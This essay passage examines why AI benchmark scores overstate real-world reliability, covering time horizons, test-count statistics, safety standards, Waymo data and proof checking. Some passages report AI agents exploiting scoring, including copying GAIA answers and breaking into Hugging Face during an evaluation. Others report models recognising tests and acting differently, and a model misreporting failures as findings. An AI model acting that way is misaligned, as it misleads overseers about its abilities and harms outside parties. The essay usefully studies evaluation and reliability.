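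Another benchmark in the essay tests whether code works and whether it is secure. The leading agent, built on Claude Fable 5, wrote working code for 72.6% of tasks but scored 29% on security. A plausible reason is that developers can easily reward code that passes its tests, and those tests rarely check for security holes.

Greater capability could even make such failures more consistent. Hägele and colleagues warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately, so the remaining errors will be mostly systematic. Averaging many attempts would not remove systematic errors.

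## Why success under test may not carry over to use

Benchmarks favour work that a program can check, which is also the easiest work to train on. A model therefore tends to score best on the kind of work it has practised most, which may not be the work its users need. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google each published results from their own staff's work that give a rough idea of how much difference this makes.

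### Automatic grading and finished work

Few jobs are as self-contained as METR's tasks or come with a program to grade the result. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, and in its original study agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the grading.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared automatic test results with reviewers' judgments of the same code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects, and its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. When reviewers read the code as the projects' maintainers would, they found none of it ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation or code too untidy for others to maintain. Even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes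 of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task. The automatic tests hadn't malfunctioned, but they checked only whether the code worked, and maintainers needed more than that. The sample was small, and the model is now old.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a broader trial, in which Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

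Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it, so the 65% is not a success rate. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It would then meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. The share of tasks the model fully completes can therefore stay near zero for years and then climb quickly.

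Some of the mistakes would have been hard to spot in a finished report. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's style.

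Epoch's average also understates what the models can do, because it leaves out a task that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it. Hong tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, and none met the employee standard on the remaining kinds of work.

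### Success rates inside the laboratories

Epoch's trial covered a handful of tasks at one small organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on everyday use of coding agents by the company's researchers. OpenAI estimated how long each delegated task would take a person and how often agents finished without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below show the success rates for two bands of task length, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows show the horizons that METR's formula gives if its curve passes through both rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its band.

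| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR found even wider differences between fields in a 2025 follow-up to its original study. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

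Google published comparable data in Gemini 4 Argon's model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. Faisal reports 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure matches the table.

Naam, an author and investor, compared these internal figures with the benchmark trend. His converted horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For Google, the horizon predicted from benchmarks was about six hours, while staff got nine minutes. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but those are less comparable because they use an estimate of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on 1 September instead of horizons for the same models. He concludes that charts of exponential growth badly mislead people about both AI's present abilities and its future growth.

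The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is a conversion rather than a measurement, but METR's November update allows a rough check. METR put the best 50% horizon at about 40 hours. If the curve has the same shape as Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 26 times Google's. That gap is somewhat smaller than Naam's but still very large.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project. When it once had contractors fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that software. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, OpenAI would assign the same task a much shorter length than METR would. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by 5 and by 18 reduces the gap to between about 2 and 7. The smaller gap shouldn't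 reassure a manager at OpenAI much, though, because the alternative to the agent there is a researcher who knows the code.

The two sides may also count failure differently. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its set, but researchers sometimes delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Opus 4.6's does, that alone would make the 80% horizon ten times shorter, while the 50% horizon would fall by less than half. Naam's essay includes a response to this objection, and OpenAI's adjusted figure may already allow for some impossible tasks. In any case, the ratio of 33 is fragile because it depends on an 80% horizon, which is sensitive to how failures are counted.

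The growth rates are more informative than the ratio. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than the benchmark trend. If both trends continued and the internal horizon stayed about 18 times shorter than METR's, real use would lag the benchmark by around four doublings, or one to two years. The benchmark would then be an early indicator of what users will get.

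The implied 80% horizon hardly moved over the same seven months. Naam finds the same thing in OpenAI's data from June to October, when the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolated. These results are consistent with capability growing without much growth in reliability, so that agents finish many more long tasks but the length of task that staff can hand over with reasonable confidence stays about the same.

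The evidence for that pattern is thin. Both 80% horizons in the table are extrapolations from success rates well below 80%. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for March would drop from 13 minutes to less than 6, and the horizon would have nearly tripled by October. The mix of tasks also changed. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have learned what to delegate, which would raise success rates without any change in the models. They may equally have delegated harder work within each band, which would hide a real improvement.

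METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the task fixed. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a small pilot, and its task resembles a benchmark more than most office work does because a script's speed is easy to measure. Still, the stronger model clearly helped people who were there to direct it and catch its mistakes.

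### Training and choosing models for the test

Benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness even when developers don't cheat. Suppose useful code must both pass its tests and be easy for other people to maintain, and a model achieves each half of the time, independently. A quarter of its work is then useful. Now suppose training that rewards only passing the tests raises the pass rate to 90% and leaves maintainability unchanged. The benchmark score rises by 40 points, but the useful share rises by only 20, from 25% to 45%. The model has improved, but by less than its score suggests. If the training also taught it to write convoluted code that happened to pass, the useful share could even fall.

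Benchmark designers can't easily avoid overstating real-world performance, because any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. As METR argues in its January note, making gradable tasks that avoid this problem in effect requires building more realistic training exercises than the laboratories have, which is hard.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* describes how training could lengthen a model's time horizon without anyone intending it. During 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR then had only 14 tasks in that range. Short public descriptions showed that most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, and AI companies had commercial reasons to train on both. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

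The essay also suggested that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR researcher replied that a quite different curve also gave an exponential, and another reader got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. The essay's author accepted this but still saw a risk in the overlap between METR's topics and the laboratories' priorities. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons. METR has since added more tasks, which makes a lucky success or two matter less but doesn't remove the overlap.

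Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar overlap. The three measures that showed acceleration all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where laboratories have deliberately sought improvement and programs can check the answers. One measure showed no acceleration, though Epoch had too little early data on it to be sure. It tests models without tools, which recent training has not focused on. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

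Choosing the model with the highest test score also tends to overstate how well it will do in use, even if nobody trains for the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would succeed on 80% of tasks in use, and releases the one that scores highest on 100 test tasks. Luck alone spreads the scores by about 4 points either side of 80%, so the best of the 20 will typically score around 87%, though it will still succeed on only 80% of tasks in use. With 10,000 test tasks, the score would be inflated by less than one point, so a larger test largely fixes this problem. But it wouldn't help with the unmaintainable code if the added tests also ignored maintainability.

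### Tests that a model recognises or exploits

A tester also has to assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is a safe assumption for a kitting robot. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about AI benchmarks and can often detect when it is in one, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. People scored 0.92. Models and people both recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of conversations.

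Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked, without being asked, that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. These results are over a year old, and the 13% figure leaves out any suspicion the model did not state.

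A model that recognises a test may take more care and so avoid failures such as skipping an identity check, but recognising the test makes little difference to whether it can solve a mathematics problem. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks it believes are real work and in 0.1% of tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and never mistakes real work for a test, the measured rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the rate in use. Even a million tests would not correct this, because they would only estimate the 0.19% more precisely.

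An agent can also raise its score by exploiting how a test awards points, as some agents did when they went straight to online copies of GAIA's answers. METR's reviewers look for such exploits, but any they miss count as successes. These successes don't carry over to real work, which has no answer file to find.

Real use can expose failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures and began to monitor entire runs. OpenAI notes that the persistence that lets such a model solve hard open problems also gives it more chances to take an unwanted action. A short test can't reveal actions that an agent would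 take only later in a long run.

An incident that same month showed how much damage a capable agent can do in pursuit of a score. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR independently investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

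A weaker agent with the same aim would probably have failed to get in, and the harm would have been limited to a spoiled test result. These agents were skilled enough to turn a problem with one company's evaluation into a break-in at another. One incident can't show whether such failures are becoming more or less common, but the damage each one does matters as well as how often they happen. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, the total damage rises by 50%.

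METR pointed out in a January note that doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the amount of work that people can automate. Even if a stronger agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

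## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

Even if the test tasks match the real work and the system behaves the same way on both, a tester still has to decide how many tasks the system must complete without a failure before anyone relies on it. A short formula gives the number. Testing that much is practical for modest failure rates, but the rates required in aviation would take hundreds of thousands of years of operation to demonstrate.

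### Counting trials

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester makes *n* large enough that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

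The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The first count matches METR's estimate that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 tasks in each range of task lengths. At 1,000 picks a day, the kitting robot could complete the test in three days for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and in a month for 1 in 10,000.

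Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials by 58%, from 2,995 to 4,742, and the tester has to decide in advance whether to allow it. A tester who plans 2,995 trials, sees a failure and then continues to 4,742 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The larger number also applies only if nobody repairs the system after the failure, because a repaired system is a different one.

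To be likely to pass, a system must be much more reliable than the claim requires. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995. To have a 90% chance of completing those trials without a failure, its true failure rate must be no higher than about 1 in 28,000.

### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the operational profile, the mix of inputs the system receives in use. Repeating the same tasks violates this assumption. The Princeton team ran each of 26 TauBench tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent always gave the same result on a given task, those runs would provide only as much information as 26 trials. Even with no failures, 26 trials only support a claim that the failure rate is below 11%.

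Clustered failures cause a similar problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model the chance of failure as depending on whether the previous run failed. If failures came in bursts averaging ten, a tester would need roughly 30,000 clean trials instead of 2,995 to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because even an unreliable system would often have long stretches without failure.

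A failure-free record also applies only to the mix of requests that produced it. Suppose an agent always mishandles a type of request that makes up 1 in 2,000 of those it receives, and handles all others correctly. Its failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and it has about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without receiving such a request. If 1 in 20 requests at another company are of that type, the agent's failure rate there is 5%.

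Finally, someone has to notice the failures. That is easy if the robot drops a bracket, but much harder if an agent writes a plausible report with a wrong conclusion.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Industrial standards set targets that show how quickly the count becomes impractical. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, the levels require failure rates below 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. Even the strictest needs only about 30,000 clean trials. For equipment that works continuously, the standard sets limits per hour:

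| Target | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 |

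The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

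In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester with one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait would still be 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allowed testing more than ten.

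Butler and Finelli also considered whether a trend in failure rates could replace the missing hours of failure-free operation. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time and measured the failure rate after each repair. In the trend they fitted to one program, each repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about four, which is exponential improvement. But rarer bugs take longer to find. Reaching the target failure rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

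Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, but the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also derived a rule for someone who starts with no relevant knowledge. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least another 1,000 hours and a 95% chance of lasting at least another 53.

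According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Schäbe and Braband (2015) point out in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation, among other evidence, for SIL 3 and 4, without further explanation. By the formula, a million failure-free hours support a failure rate of about 3 in a million per hour, which is 30 times the limit for SIL 3 and 300 times the limit for SIL 4.

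Aviation regulators left software faults out of the one-in-a-billion target and relied on rules for good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower rate must have separate protection that doesn't depend on the same software.

Some of this pessimism depends on the cost of hardware. A developer can run 100,000 copies of a language model at once, and together they accumulate 300 million hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that a tester would need only 16 days to verify a system that handles one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. But the copies need realistic and varied work, and somebody has to judge the results. This may be feasible for a model that writes and runs code in a sandbox. It is much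 harder for a model that negotiates with suppliers, because the developer would have to simulate the suppliers, and the reliability claim would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

### Self-driving cars

The largest public record of this kind for an AI system comes from self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

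Testing for more common outcomes takes fewer miles. The estimate is 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Proving a small improvement over human drivers takes more miles than proving parity. Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

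Ten years later, one company has nearly covered the 275 million miles. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
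| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The reductions in injuries and airbag deployments are far too large to be luck. In the last row, Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes against an expected 58. With so few events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still a large improvement.

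Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would support an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. One death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A fleet that was truly 80% safer than human drivers would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so failing that test would be weak evidence against the fleet's safety.

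Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities that get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

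An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general finding. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

### What prior belief can contribute

The trial count ignores what an assessor usually knows about a system before testing it, such as how its makers designed it and how similar systems have performed. High capability might be part of that knowledge. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but the usual method requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is. Few people can justify that much detail, and when testing produces few or no failures, the details they invent can determine the result.

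Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the system meets a demanding goal, a failure rate of ε or lower. The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the reliability claim.

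When there are no failures, this worst case is simple. With probability θ, the system only just meets the goal and fails at rate ε. Otherwise it fails at a rate just above the claimed limit *p*, where it is unacceptable but as hard as possible to expose. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests, and its engineers aimed for 1 in 10,000. The formula gives these counts:

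| Confidence before testing that the agent meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessor starts at even odds that the claim is true, the number of failure-free tests needed is close to the 2,995 given by the standard formula. Starting with a well-founded 90% confidence cuts the testing by nearly three quarters. At 95%, the assessor is already confident enough to need no tests, which is why the reasons for that confidence matter so much.

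If the evidence justifies only 50% prior confidence but the company enters 90%, it will stop testing too early, after 830 clean trials, and report 95% confidence. The correct figure at that point is 68%, or 19% if the evidence justifies only 10% prior confidence.

Zhao and colleagues set a goal for self-driving cars of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. If assessors are 90% confident before testing that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death would support the claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The standard formula requires 275 million miles. If assessors start with 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

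A failure also adds more to the required distance when the prior is strong. For a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, one death raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After a death, the worst case includes the possibility that a system meeting the goal is almost perfect. Such a system would hardly ever cause a death, so a death suggests that the car doesn't meet the goal.

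A capability score alone can rarely justify a θ of 90%. An agent that scores 99% on tasks like its real work fails about once in 100, which is evidence against a claim that it fails only once in 1,000. A perfect score on 500 such tasks would support the claim, but only as much as 500 failure-free trials would. Capability on harder or more specific tests may be more informative. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, to the extent that the simulations are realistic and the crashes are typical.

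Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems, developed and checked in similar ways, that met the goal in service. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no opinion and then sees *n* successes in a row should expect the next system to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But confirming that each system fails at most once in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, so the short test for the ninth system would depend on about 240,000 trials of the first eight. The new system must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

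Zhao and colleagues see more promise in simple safety mechanisms outside the learned part of the system, such as a monitor that stops the car. Engineers can verify these with conventional methods, and the resulting confidence doesn't depend on how capable the driving model is.

### Evidence that expires

All these counts assume that the system in service is the one that passed the test. Jones (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini describing the RAND calculation as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". A new model breaks that assumption, so the count restarts from zero unless someone can show why the old results should still apply.

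Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the 69 million miles it needed. The assessor is fairly confident, but not certain, that the second version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the first, the old miles count in full. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the first did, because the analysis assumes only that it is probably no worse than the first, not that it has a 90% chance of meeting the design goal. An assessor who could justify that 90% directly for the new version would do better to start the assessment from scratch.

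Driving more miles with the old version eventually stops helping. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, but it is not evidence of how reliable the new version would be if it were worse. The small remaining chance that it is worse then largely determines the result of the calculation.

Evidence of reliability also weakens when a system's surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter replaced only about 120 in summer. They left software updates to future work.

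The claim that a new AI model is no worse than the one it replaces has to hold for the failure in question. Newer models are usually more capable, but that does not by itself justify 99% confidence in the claim. When Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5, it gave more correct answers on AA-Omniscience but also more false ones, so a buyer worried about false answers would have been wrong to assume that the new version was no worse.

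Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers in other fields preserve evidence of reliability when they change a design. The engineers change one part at a time, show that the new part is better than the old one and keep the interactions between parts simple. Even then, a repair can introduce a new fault, and some large programs reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to make the program worse as better. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour on any input, so this part-by-part argument is hard to make for a new model.

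The rarer a failure is, the harder it is to test a software version for it before the next version replaces it. Quartz puts Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, it covers 3 million miles in less than a week. If a version has Waymo's present injury rate, that distance is almost always enough to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths would take about 16 months. If Waymo replaced its software every three months, it would have time to test each version's injury rate but not its death rate.

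Waymo deals with this by pooling the miles from all its software releases. It points out that safety researchers do the same for other technologies, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. The pooled record shows how the whole service has performed so far. To judge whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies on its own tests against acceptance criteria and on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

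A company that uses a language-model agent has less data, and new models arrive sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about two months after Fable 5.1. An agent that handles 100 requests a day would see about 6,000 in that time. Even if none failed, that would support a claimed failure rate no lower than 1 in 2,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days, during which METR's 50% horizon would double nearly three times at its recent pace. If the company gave each new model harder work, the operational profile would change as well.

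The company could keep using the old model until the test was complete, but it would go without the improvements until then. It could also rerun a large set of automatic tests on each new model, which takes little work where a program can detect every failure. A developer whose model handles a million requests a day reaches 30,000 requests in under an hour, but still has to find out which ones failed.

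Another answer is to start small and extend use as the record grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft type, which may have made only about 1,000 test flights before certification. At that point, regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months of service with a few aircraft. Those months then supply evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for someone with no prior knowledge, 1,000 failure-free flights give a 95% chance of completing only the next 53 without failure, so the first step depends heavily on confidence in the design. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a later version for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping.

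Waymo introduces new cities and vehicles in a similar order. In July 2026 it was preparing to give employees driverless rides in four new cities before opening to the public, and was testing its software on a new type of car with a specialist on board. An AI developer could likewise release a model for a few low-stakes tasks first, then for more. But each stage has to last long enough to produce its evidence, and a replacement model would have to start again at an early stage.

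## When checking the output can replace trust in the model

A company that can check every answer before using it doesn't need 30,000 clean trials of each new model. Suppose it has a perfect verifier, a separate check that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. If an agent succeeds on half of its independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time needs 66 attempts for the same chance, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 688.

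This is a practical use of pass@k, and raw capability is enough here. Wrong attempts cost money but never reach the user, and a more capable model just lowers the cost. The attempts must be independent, or nearly so. An agent that always fails a particular task will fail all 688 attempts, but the user then gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that had stood since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on-off switches meets every condition on a list, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm still needs exponential time, at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

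OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations on the same day. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Both companies also released proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, even if it produced many bad drafts first.

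The same goes for ten earlier results that OpenAI released in the summer with Lean proofs, at a cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. That is the most important missing number for estimating the model's success rate, but it has no bearing on whether the ten theorems are true.

A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Anthropic used AI models to compare the two. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, though either algorithm refutes the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*,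 read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. For OpenAI's ten results, a reader has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

The checker also can't show whether a theorem is useful. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store, so it wouldn't make a company's scheduling software faster.

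Putting a claim into checkable form can also be hard work. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proof step he had left out of an earlier account because it was so obvious. The step is that a few simple operations on the outputs of a fast program can also be done fast, but formalising it in Lean is very complicated. Fortnow's main example of a result without a Lean proof was out of date by the time he published, because OpenAI had just released one.

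### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers are worse than Lean. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a fraction *r* of right answers and a fraction *a* of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*a* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

With a verifier that accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the formula gives:

| Model is right | Accepted answers that are wrong |
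|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 50% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

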